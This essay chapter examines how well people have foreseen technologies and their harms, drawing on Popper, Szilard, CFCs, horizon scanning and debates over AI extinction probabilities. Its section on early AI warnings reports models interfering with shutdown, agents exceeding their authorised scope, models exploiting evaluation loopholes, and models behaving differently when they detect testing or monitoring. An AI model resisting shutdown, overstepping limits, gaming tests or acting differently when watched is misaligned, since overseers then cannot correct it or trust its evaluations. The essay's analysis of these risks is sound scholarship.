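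The arrival of more advanced AI belongs to the favourable group, because AI is an information technology with several measured trends, and the mistakes of 2022 came from expecting too little progress. Mirror bacteria and molecular manufacturing have more in common with the items on Kahn and Wiener's list that did badly, because they have no long record of falling costs or rising performance to extend. This does not mean that they have a 45% chance of arriving, because Kahn and Wiener chose innovations they considered very likely, and the success rate of such a list is a poor guide to a technology chosen because it would be dangerous.

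Most of the studies assess only predictions of an invention's arrival, so there is least evidence on how well people predict what a technology will do once it exists, which matters most to a risk analyst. Wise scored both kinds of prediction and found that people were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technological changes than the changes themselves.

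## Foreseeing an invention and foreseeing its harm

The philosopher Karl Popper was far more pessimistic about prediction than Wise. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued on logical grounds that nobody can predict the course of history. His argument does not make long-range forecasts of dangerous technologies pointless, but it helps to explain why people so often fail to foresee harms.

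### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws or trends from which a social scientist can foretell its course. Marxism was one of his main targets. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
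3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism, which aims to supply one, therefore fails.

The first step is hard to dispute, since discoveries such as antibiotics have changed history. Popper called the second step decisive. A forecaster who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. Someone who wrote out the special theory of relativity in 1900 would have discovered it five years before Einstein, rather than predicted his discovery. Popper also offered a formal proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, its conclusion is that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. Popper held that a society likewise cannot predict its own future knowledge.

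*Popper and the Course of History*, in Mises Wire, argues that the second step is true only by definition. A professor cannot show that his students will fail some exam questions by pointing out that they don't know the answers to the questions they can't answer. In the same way, Popper's logic cannot show that any important discoveries lie ahead, though some very probably do, as the commentary accepts. More usefully, the commentary mentions in passing that people in the early twentieth century predicted television in outline without knowing how to make a television set.

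Popper argued that we cannot predict the content of a future discovery, but a forecaster can still say that chemists will probably find a better battery material by 2040, provided she does not claim to know which one. Trend extrapolation works the same way, so Farmer and Lafond could forecast the cost of solar panels without naming the improvements that would lower it.

Popper distrusted trends because a trend describes only one stretch of history and can reverse when the conditions behind it change, whereas a scientific law holds everywhere and always. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, adds that we can never be sure we know all of those conditions, so we cannot say how long a trend will last. Thomas Malthus, for example, predicted mass starvation by extending the population trends of his day, but he could not have known how much farmers would later learn about growing food.

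Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, uses this distinction to criticize forecasts of advanced AI. He argues that climate scientists can look ahead to 2100 because they rely on physical laws, while people who forecast AI have only trends, and trends stop. He is answering Max Daniel, a researcher who thought the two kinds of forecast differed only in degree. Daniel pointed out that one can predict what computing power will cost in a given year if Moore's law continues. Masrani replies that it need not continue, but he accepts that people may extend a trend as long as they do not extend it arbitrarily far. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about a forecast horizon, and we can learn more about that from hindcasts than from a logical proof. Masrani's contrast is also less sharp than he suggests, because the climate of 2100 depends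 on how much fuel people burn, which no physical law fixes.

Popper accepted conditional predictions, which have the form "if X happens, Y will happen", and thought they were the normal product of science. Astronomers can predict eclipses outright only because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats itself. An exploratory engineer's results are conditional predictions, such as "if somebody builds a rocket with these proportions, it will reach orbit". So Popper's argument does not apply to feasibility studies either, but it does apply to any technology or harm that depends on science nobody has done yet.

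### Szilard and the missing element

The physicist Leo Szilard is the standard example of someone who foresaw both an invention and its danger. On 12 September 1933, he thought of a nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street, after reading a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel them. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons could double at every step. After 80 doublings there would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard later recalled that he had thought of atomic bombs as well as industrial power.

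Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons, in December 1938, so by Szilard's own account he was five years early. His writing from the time is less impressive. Leo Szilard Online's *Invention and Discovery* says the patent application he filed in July 1934 was for the atomic bomb and covered explosions and critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction. The nuclear history blog Restricted Data examines the patent in detail and concludes that it is "definitely not a bomb, and not really a reactor". These accounts may be compatible, since an inventor can mention an explosion without describing a device that could produce one.

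In Szilard's main example, carbon absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and releases a single one, and beryllium absorbs the single neutron and releases a pair. Each reaction sets off only one more, so the number of reactions does not grow. He also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, but that reaction uses up energy. He had no evidence that any element behaved as his idea required. In a passage drafted in March 1934 and later removed, he named uranium and thorium, but he picked them because they are radioactive, which is not a sign that a nucleus will split.

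So Szilard had made a conditional prediction, that a chain reaction was possible if a suitable element existed. He could not name the element because fission had not yet been discovered, and it was the kind of discovery that Popper thought nobody could anticipate. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, he describes testing indium, getting nowhere and giving up. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent, but a few weeks later he heard about fission and cancelled the letter. In March 1939 he and Walter Zinn confirmed in an afternoon that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the first working chain reaction to 2 December 1942.

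Szilard's early idea meant that he had little catching up to do in 1939. But Restricted Data argues that an official who ignored the patent in 1934 would have acted reasonably, because the essential part was missing and much of the rest was wrong. Even after the news from Berlin, Enrico Fermi, one of the leading nuclear physicists, called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant ten per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

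When Szilard heard about fission, he thought of H. G. Wells, whose novel *The World Set Free* (1914) contains atomic bombs. In a passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum, a bomb dropped near a palace leaves a crater like a small volcano's. Wells foresaw the harm but hardly any of the technology, since his bombs keep exploding for days and involve no chain reaction. A reader in 1914 could learn from the novel what atomic bombs might do to a city, but not whether anyone could make one.

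Anyone who can foresee a bomb can easily foresee its direct harm, because destruction is its purpose. But scientists did not calculate until the early 1980s, almost forty years after the first nuclear weapons were built, that smoke from burning cities might cool the climate enough to ruin harvests.

### A gas designed to be safe

Refrigerators of the 1920s contained gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks could kill people. In 1928 the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors set out to find a refrigerant that would neither poison anyone nor catch fire. They chose a chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC, a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, which met both requirements. Midgley demonstrated this to an audience of chemists in 1930 by breathing some in and blowing out a candle with it.

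CFCs are so stable that they survive in the lower atmosphere for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom, which attacks ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine, which can then react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, when manufacturers were making roughly 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year.

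Midgley's team had checked for the dangers they knew from other refrigerants. They could not have foreseen the loss of ozone without knowing how chlorine behaves in the stratosphere, which chemists worked out only in the 1970s. James Lovelock had invented a detector sensitive enough to find traces of CFCs in the air. He found them all over the Atlantic but wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard, which was correct as far as breathing them went. Molina and Rowland did not foresee the deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, which British scientists reported in 1985. The models of the time had not predicted it because they left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds.

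The chemical stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them last long enough to reach the ozone layer. Running the 1930 tests more thoroughly would therefore have made CFCs look even safer.

People knew what they wanted to invent before they made CFCs, but Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays by accident in 1895 while studying electric currents in glass tubes. Doctors were using X-rays within months, and users soon reported burns. The cancers took years to appear. Nobody in 1890 could have listed either the rays or the injuries as future risks.

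| | Harm foreseen | Harm not foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology foreseen** | Szilard's chain reaction, apart from the element | CFCs |
| **Technology not foreseen** | Wells's atomic bombs | X-rays |

### Why harms are harder to foresee

An inventor needs only one design that works, but showing that the invention is harmless requires ruling out every way it could cause damage, including through parts of the world the inventor has never studied. Midgley's team needed to understand refrigerators, but fully assessing the risk also required atmospheric chemistry.

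Many harms appear only at a large scale. One leaking refrigerator has no measurable effect on the ozone layer. Testing a product before sale can similarly miss rare injuries. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in a thousand. The chance that a trial with 3,000 people includes no such case is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, so even an honest trial of that size can find no harm and cannot confidently rule out a rate of one in a thousand. If ten million people then use the product, about 10,000 of them will be seriously harmed.

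People also use inventions in ways that the designer did not plan. The CFCs in a refrigerator are supposed to stay inside it, but after the Second World War manufacturers began to put CFCs in spray cans, which release all of their gas in normal use. An analyst in 1930 who understood the chemistry perfectly would still have underestimated the harm if she had counted only refrigerators.

Other dangers come from combining technologies. Szilard's 1933 idea had nothing to do with rockets, but nuclear warheads on long-range missiles cut the warning of an attack from hours to about half an hour. An analyst would not have time to check every combination, because a list of 100 technologies contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, most of no interest.

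Popper's argument applies most directly to harms that depend on science nobody has done yet. A study of what known science permits can show that a technology is possible, but it cannot rule out a harm whose mechanism is still unknown. Saying that we know of no way a technology could cause a disaster is a much weaker claim than saying that it cannot cause one, and the difference is greatest for technologies that affect poorly understood systems, such as ecosystems or the upper atmosphere.

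New knowledge can also prevent harms, as it did with the famine Malthus predicted. Sometimes that knowledge comes from the warning itself. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn what was likely to cause a revolution and change their practices to avoid one. A warning that leads people to prevent the harm may look like a false alarm, which makes forecasts of harm harder to score than forecasts of inventions.

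### Early warnings about AI

People warned of dangers from advanced AI decades before anyone could build it. Three of the best-known warnings come from the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. These warnings contain checkable claims, but they are famous partly because later events made them seem relevant, so their record is weak evidence of how accurate such warnings are in general.

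Good imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also expected the machine to rely on a very large artificial neural network, as today's leading AI systems do, though he suggested linking its parts with tiny radio transmitters. Nobody can yet say whether he was right about the explosion. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, but people still direct it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats a dramatic acceleration by 2030 as one plausible outcome, along with steady progress and a slowdown.

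Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from changing the goal, because each of these helps it succeed. He wrote that a chess-playing robot, unless designed with special care, would resist being turned off and try to break into other machines to copy itself. Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for about twenty years, and none has done this. Omohundro could fairly reply that these programs know nothing beyond the board, and that he meant systems able to plan in the wider world. That would limit his prediction to a kind of system that hardly existed until the last few years.

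Some evidence from these newer systems supports this view. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, reported in 2025 that some language models had interfered with a shutdown procedure in order to finish a set of tasks. Developers have since reported that agents (AI systems that carry out long series of actions on a computer) went outside their authorised scope while pursuing an assigned goal. An AI that removes an obstacle to its task is behaving much as Omohundro expected. However, a simpler explanation is that these systems may have learned to take shortcuts because developers train them by rewarding them for completing tasks, without any general tendency to preserve themselves or gain resources. If they had such a tendency, it should appear across many unrelated tasks, including ones where nothing in training rewarded it, and nobody has clearly demonstrated that.

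Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. This supports Omohundro's predictions less than it first appears to. He discussed this kind of cheating, but he expected a rational AI to guard against it, because a false record of success does not achieve the goal.

Bostrom's warning about testing has held up better. He argued that an AI with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well while it was weak and being watched, and to act on those goals only once nobody could stop it, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. To behave this way, an AI must be able to tell when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues find that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. This counts as a specific prediction that has come partly true, and few people in 2014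 would have considered it a practical problem for software testers.

The rest of his scenario requires a model to hold a harmful goal, hide it for a long time and then act on it. Researchers have produced pieces of this in staged experiments, where some models behaved differently when there were signs that they were being monitored. No public evidence shows a model in ordinary use keeping up such a plan. The last step can't be tested yet because no AI is in a position where nobody could stop it, and testing it would be dangerous if one were. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that evidence for one step toward a catastrophe does not automatically support the others.

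Omohundro and Bostrom both concentrated on what an AI might do to pursue its own goals, but the best-documented harms so far have come from people misusing AI. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, though they say there is limited systematic data on how common these are. A regulator who had prepared only for the dangers in Bostrom's book would have missed these harms.

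The warnings may also have affected whether their predictions come true. Some developers work on making AI systems accept correction partly because they have read them, so a prediction may fail because people took it seriously. But language models also learn from stories and essays about AIs that resist their makers, so some of the behaviour that seems to confirm the warnings might be imitation.

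### How horizon scanning works

Good, Omohundro and Bostrom each worked out a danger largely by argument. Horizon scanning is more organised. A group of experts tries to list emerging issues before most people in the field have heard of them. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, has led a yearly scan for conservation since 2009. The latest edition covers 15 issues, from new AI tools to forest finance, according to BES-Net's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. Other groups have used a similar method for bioengineering. Bonnie Wintle led a British and American group that published a scan in 2017, and Luke Kemp led a larger, more international group of 38 that published another in 2020.

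Each participant first submits a few candidate issues, often after asking colleagues for ideas. Everyone then scores the whole list in private, giving more points to issues that are new, plausible and potentially important. The organisers drop the lowest-scoring issues, and the group discusses the rest, usually after some members have looked into issues outside their own specialities. Everyone then scores the remaining issues again, and the group publishes those with the highest scores. The 2017 group cut 70 candidates to 20. The 2020 group also chose 20, including gene drives in agriculture (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population) and malicious uses of chemicals that act on the brain.

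The discussion matters because averaging puts anything that only one person understands at a disadvantage. Suppose five people score issues out of 1,000, and a specialist gives an obscure hazard 900 while the other four give it 200. Its average is 340, so it ranks below a familiar issue that everybody scores at 450. If the specialist persuades two of the others to raise their scores to 700, the average becomes 540 and the obscure hazard ranks higher. A persuasive speaker can also raise the scores of a bad idea, which is one reason to keep the final scores private.

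A scan can therefore bring together what somebody already knows. This is useful because a hazard familiar to a few chemists may be unknown to the officials who would have to deal with it. But people can't submit a hazard that no one has thought of. And if a group of physicists had scored Szilard's idea in 1934, they would probably have put it near the bottom, with good reason.

*Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed how the 15 topics from the first conservation scan had developed in the scientific literature and the news. Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had had widespread effects. Six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged. So 11 of the 15 (73%) had had at least moderate effects.

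This looks good for a list of little-known issues, but we do not know how many of 15 topics picked by a well-read journalist in 2009 would have done as well. Sutherland also led both the scan and the review. The outcome was not fully independent of the scan. In The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), the organisers say they hope the tenth edition will help to shape research agendas. If the first edition did so, some of the later papers on its topics exist because of it. *Ten Years On* also reports that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the issues and more involved in them. This may be a benefit of the scan, but it is not evidence that the scan predicted well.

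The review cannot show what the scan missed, because it started from the scan's own list. If 12 important conservation issues had emerged over the decade and the scan had named 11 of them, it would have missed one. If 100 had emerged, it would have missed 89. The review would report 11 out of 15 in both cases. For somebody worried about catastrophic hazards, the number of issues missed matters more than the share of listed issues that emerged.

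To estimate it, a reviewer would have to work backwards. She could use an independent record, such as new safety regulations, to list the hazards that came to light during the decade, then search the earlier scans for each one. This would be a better test, but it would count only the hazards that people had recognised by the time of the review. A 1935 scan that left out CFCs would have passed in 1945, 1955 and 1965.

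## How much weight a hypothetical risk deserves

A horizon scan gives officials a list of hazards, but they still have to decide how much money and attention each hazard deserves. This is hardest for a technology that nobody has built, because there are no injuries to count and critics can fairly ask whether anyone should be working on it. Ethicists had this argument about nanotechnology in the 2000s, and similar arguments have returned in the debate about AI.

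### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised ethicists who discussed nanotechnology that might one day give people new senses, connect their brains to machines or let them live for ever. He objected to sentences that begin with a technology that might be possible, then drop the "if" and end with a consequence that demands attention now.

One of Nordmann's examples is about ageing. It is reasonable to say that if we could ever stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research can achieve this soon is already an accomplice to murder. The first statement leaves open whether the treatment is possible. If we accepted the second, we would have to support the research however unlikely it was to succeed. Nordmann quotes nobody who goes quite this far. Aubrey de Grey,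 whom he cites, said only that he saw no difference between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

Extending a trend can make people forget that a technology is still hypothetical. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a few years later, and at a similar rate of progress they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that choosing letters by concentrating hard is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend. In 2023, two American groups reported brain implants that turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The extrapolation was too optimistic, but much closer than Nordmann's criticism would suggest.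 His distinction still holds because these implants pick up the brain's signals for moving the mouth and tongue, not thoughts.

People can also stop treating a technology as hypothetical because nobody has shown it to be impossible. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that assuming artificial intelligence to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that we should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann objected that this reasoning would make us take almost anything seriously. Bostrom's conclusion looks better now than it did in 2007, mainly because AI has made measurable progress since then. That progress is a much better reason to take the possibility seriously than the lack of a disproof.

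Nordmann also called ethical concern "a scarce resource" and worried that people were wasting it on implausible futures. While ethicists discussed machines that might read minds, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that could change a patient's movements and mood at the flick of a switch. In *Against nanoethics*, the physicist Richard Jones calls this an opportunity cost and applies the argument to molecular nanotechnology.

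However, Nordmann gives no evidence that concern for distant technologies reduces concern for present ones. An alarming scenario may attract people who would otherwise have ignored the subject. The grey goo headlines of 2003 made nanotechnology a public issue a year before the Royal Society's group called for research on nanoparticles, and they may have helped that call get attention.

### Likelihood and importance

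Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied to Nordmann in 2008 that likelihood alone is a poor guide to what deserves attention. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an unlikely outcome is worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. For example, a 1% chance of a million deaths amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, compared with 900 for a 90% chance of a thousand deaths. Roache also argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, scientists would have no ethical guidance about where their work might lead.

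The comparison of expected deaths leaves out how much difference attention would make. Early work on the larger danger might achieve nothing if nobody yet knows what the technology will look like, as with containment rules written for a 1986 assembler that designers later abandoned. In *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, Diane Michelfelder defends speculation on grounds that depend less on such calculations. She argues that it can draw attention to values people would otherwise neglect, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and let people raise questions nobody would otherwise ask.

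Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, takes a position between Nordmann and Roache. He accepts that speculation about future technologies has a place if people first make clear what sort of knowledge supports it, and if they do not mistake it for applied ethics. He calls such speculation explorative philosophy.

An analyst who followed this advice could examine the fear of a nanofactory arms race without believing the scenario, and note that the fear relies on analogies with earlier weapons. But an official with a budget has to decide how much weight the scenario deserves, because even spending nothing on nanofactories implies a judgement about that.

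### Hansson and the opposite possibility

Roache's argument favours whichever harm is largest, and people can imagine harms of any size. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has studied this problem since the 1990s. He uses the term "mere-possibility argument" for one that draws a conclusion just from the fact that an action might have some consequence.

He objects that for almost any imagined harm, one can imagine an opposite benefit. A new bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to a nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events. But failing to build the bridge might do so too, and we have no reason to think one chain more likely than the other. The two possibilities cancel out, so the planners can disregard both.

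The possibilities do not always cancel out. For example, the effects of releasing a foreign species of earthworm are much less certain than the effects of not releasing it. Hansson suggests giving more weight to unknown harms when an action is new, when its effects have no limit in space or time, and when it interferes with a complex system, such as the atmosphere, that people may be unable to restore. The table applies these criteria to CFCs in spray cans and to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people went to court in 2008 to try to stop the collider because they feared it would create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would swallow the Earth.

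| Criterion | CFCs in spray cans, around 1950 | Large Hadron Collider, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| New? | Yes, factories made compounds that nature does not | No, cosmic rays cause collisions at least as energetic |
| Unlimited effects? | Yes, the gases spread worldwide and last for decades | Yes, if the feared object formed and survived |
| Interferes with a complex system? | Yes, the atmosphere | No, the collisions take place inside sealed equipment |

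CFCs meet all three criteria, and an official could have worked this out in 1950 without knowing any ozone chemistry. That would have given her a reason to ask where the gas went more than twenty years before Molina and Rowland did. But many other new chemicals would also have met the criteria, and most did no comparable damage. The criteria can therefore justify investigating a substance, but they are too broad to justify banning it.

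The fear about the collider fails mainly because cosmic rays already cause similar collisions in nature. But anything a cosmic ray creates in the atmosphere flies straight through the Earth, whereas a particle created in the collider might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap such particles. These stars have survived billions of years of cosmic ray impacts.

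### Sorting scenarios without probabilities

Hansson's criteria help an official decide which unknown effects to investigate. Gregor Betz, a German philosopher of science, has proposed a way to classify specific scenarios without giving them probabilities. He sorts them into three groups: those that researchers have shown to be consistent with what we already know, those they have ruled out, and those that nobody has shown to be either.

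New research moves scenarios from one group to another. Szilard's chain reaction was in the undecided group in 1934 and was shown to be possible in 1942, when Fermi's team produced one. That same year, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Physicists then ruled this out by calculating that the burning gas would lose energy faster than it produced it. The nanofactory is still in the undecided group because the National Research Council's committee found no mistake in Drexler's arguments but could not establish that the whole system would work.

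Betz argues that worst-case planning should include undecided scenarios, which have been neither shown to be possible nor ruled out. Planners often take their worst case from computer models, but each run of a good model shows only that one particular future is possible. Futures that no run produced may be possible too. Atmospheric models of the early 1980s did not produce an ozone hole over Antarctica, but nobody had ruled one out. A planner who had treated the models' worst result as the worst possible result would have been unprepared for the hole reported in 1985.

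But Betz's method leaves an enormous group of scenarios undecided and does not rank them. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, complain that people who study human extinction tend to give priority to speculative dangers, such as AI, partly because nobody can yet rule out the ways they might kill everyone. Some of the same people dismiss climate change, about which far more is known, because they cannot find a way for it to kill everyone by itself. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction, and through which plausible pathways. This is a better question, but answering it requires the probabilities that Betz was trying to do without.

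### Long chains and many routes

Analysts usually get such probabilities by multiplying the chances that a technology is possible, that somebody builds it and that it then causes a disaster. If an analyst puts these at 50%, 40% and 10%, the chance of disaster is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%.

The overall probability is 16% if every step is twice as likely as she thought, and 0.25% if every step is half as likely. Few people could defend a guess about an unbuilt technology to within a factor of two, and errors of that size at every step make the final answer uncertain by a factor of 64.

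This is the extreme case, because some estimates would normally be too high and others too low. If the three errors were independent and each was typically a factor of two, the combined error would typically be a factor of about 3.3, giving a range from 0.6% to 6.6%. But one analyst's errors are unlikely to be independent, because someone who is too pessimistic about whether people will build a technology may well be too pessimistic about what they will do with it.

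In 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps and gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Lowering every step by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising every step by ten points, capped at 100%, gives 12.7%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, a change that small adjustments to the steps could produce.

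The number of steps matters too. Ten steps with a probability of 80% each have a combined probability of 11%, and at 90% each they have 35%. A sceptic can therefore make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and allowing some doubt at each one. The arithmetic is valid only if each figure is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. This is easy to forget, and it matters because the sixth step is often quite likely once the first five have happened.

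A long chain also describes only one route to a disaster. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%. So showing that one story about a technology is far-fetched does not show that the risk from the technology is small.

The routes by which a technology could lead to disaster are rarely independent. Suppose that ten routes all depend on the technology being possible, which has a 50% chance, and that each then has a 4% chance of leading to disaster. The total risk is 0.5 × (1 − 0.96^10), or 16.8%, which is only slightly lower than the 18.3% for ten independent routes with a 2% chance each. But the total can never exceed 50%, however many routes the analyst adds. With a hundred routes it is 49%, compared with 87% if they were independent. Someone who wants to frighten people can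 keep adding routes, and a sceptic can keep adding steps, so a careful analyst should check which steps the routes share.

A route to extinction can also pass through several hazards. Nathaniel Cooke imagines terrorists motivated by climate change, inequality and social divisions that AI-written misinformation has made worse. They release engineered germs at airports, and badly run governments fail to respond. He asks whether this would count as extinction from synthetic biology. A register with one line for each hazard would probably list it that way, without showing how the other causes contributed.

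### Can governments use AI extinction probabilities?

Some people think such estimates are so weak that governments should ignore them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for human extinction caused by AI.

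A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, as car insurers do with accidents, but nothing sufficiently similar to AI causing human extinction has ever happened. She can also calculate a risk from theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They use the many small impacts they have observed to estimate how often large ones should hit the Earth, then work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory exists for AI, so she can only offer her own judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Their median was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

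Narayanan and Kapoor think track records can't show which forecasters to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart reliably with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

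This exaggerates the difficulty, because only one question in a hundred in their example is about an event with a probability below 1%, and an examiner could ask only about such events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 4.9%, so the examiner would have good evidence that the forecaster exaggerates. She still could not be sure that he exaggerates about AI, because how well he judges 300 other rare events may not show how well he judges that one. Their point about the lack of similar cases therefore matters more than their point about enormous samples.

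They also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers, and the logarithmic score heavily penalizes anyone who gave a disaster too low a probability. A forecaster with a range of estimates therefore has reason to report a figure near the top. In a footnote they specify that she should report the average of her range. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, her middle estimate is 0.1% but her average is 3.4%. The average is also the right number for an official comparing costs and benefits, since a one-in-three chance of facing a 10% risk is worth paying to reduce. The scoring rule is therefore a weaker reason to suspect the estimates than the tendency of worried people to become forecasters.

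People who defend rough probabilities can reply that governments cannot avoid using them. Suppose a programme would halve the chance of a disaster costing £100 billion. If the programme costs £10 million, it is worth funding whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.02%. An official who rejects it as poor value is assuming the chance is lower than that, whether or not she writes down a number. She may not need a precise number. The three-step estimate above was uncertain by a factor of 64, but its whole range, from 0.25% to 16%, is above 0.02%, so it is accurate enough for this decision. If the programme cost £1 billion, it would be worth funding only if the chance were above 2%, which is inside the range, so the estimate would be too uncertain to show whether to fund it.

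Putting a number on a risk also reveals disagreements that would be hard to see if people just called the risk low. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of disaster from AI at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which would put their own limit near 0.015%.

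They object to governments using these particular probabilities, especially to justify restricting AI development, but not in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. The range of estimates supports their objection. Restrictions would be expensive, and whether they are worth it could easily depend on whether the risk is 0.25% or 12%. But they also claim that such restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader commented below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident of that claim either. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but added that the policies should also make sense if the risk is high.

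Another comment raises a problem for both sides: forecasters cannot start from an estimate of AI risk without any safety work. Companies already work on making their systems controllable, as part of making a product that people will buy. Astronomers, by contrast, can calculate the danger from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect one, and then work out how much a defence would help. A figure of 3% for AI could be the risk with enormous safety efforts or with hardly any, and an official deciding how much safety work to fund needs to know which.

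Part of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof, and better estimates would not settle that. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their risk estimates. But the public has not agreed to bear the risk, and could equally ask developers to show that it is low. Which side a reader favors probably depends on whether she thinks a mistaken restriction or a mistaken permission would be easier to reverse.

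### Acting before harm has been observed

California faced this question in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. That month he also asked a group of academics for advice. The group published the final version of its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025 and did not argue for or against any particular law.

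Bommasani and colleagues write that evidence for policy includes theoretical prediction and scientific reasoning as well as records of harm. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. This is correct, but a weapon's direct harm is unusually easy to foresee, and by 1945 physicists understood fission well enough to design a bomb. Even so, when the scientists at Los Alamos bet on the power of the first test, their guesses ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tonnes of TNT. There is no theory of similar quality for predicting whether people will lose control of an AI system, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued.

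Climate change is a closer comparison. In 1968, researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels, and they considered a 25% increase in the gas by 2000 realistic. Measured from 1968, the actual increase was about 15%. Their figure was well off, but they were right about the mechanism and direction, which would have been enough to justify measuring the gas more carefully and studying alternatives to oil.

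For AI, Bommasani and colleagues mostly recommend ways to learn more about the risks. They want developers to be more open about safety practices and tests, outside researchers to have legal protection when they examine AI models, employees to be able to report dangers, and somebody to collect records of harmful incidents. These measures are much less burdensome than stopping development. They also meet the test that Narayanan and Kapoor propose, because they would be useful even if the risk of extinction turned out to be negligible. California adopted some of them in a law that Newsom signed in September 2025.

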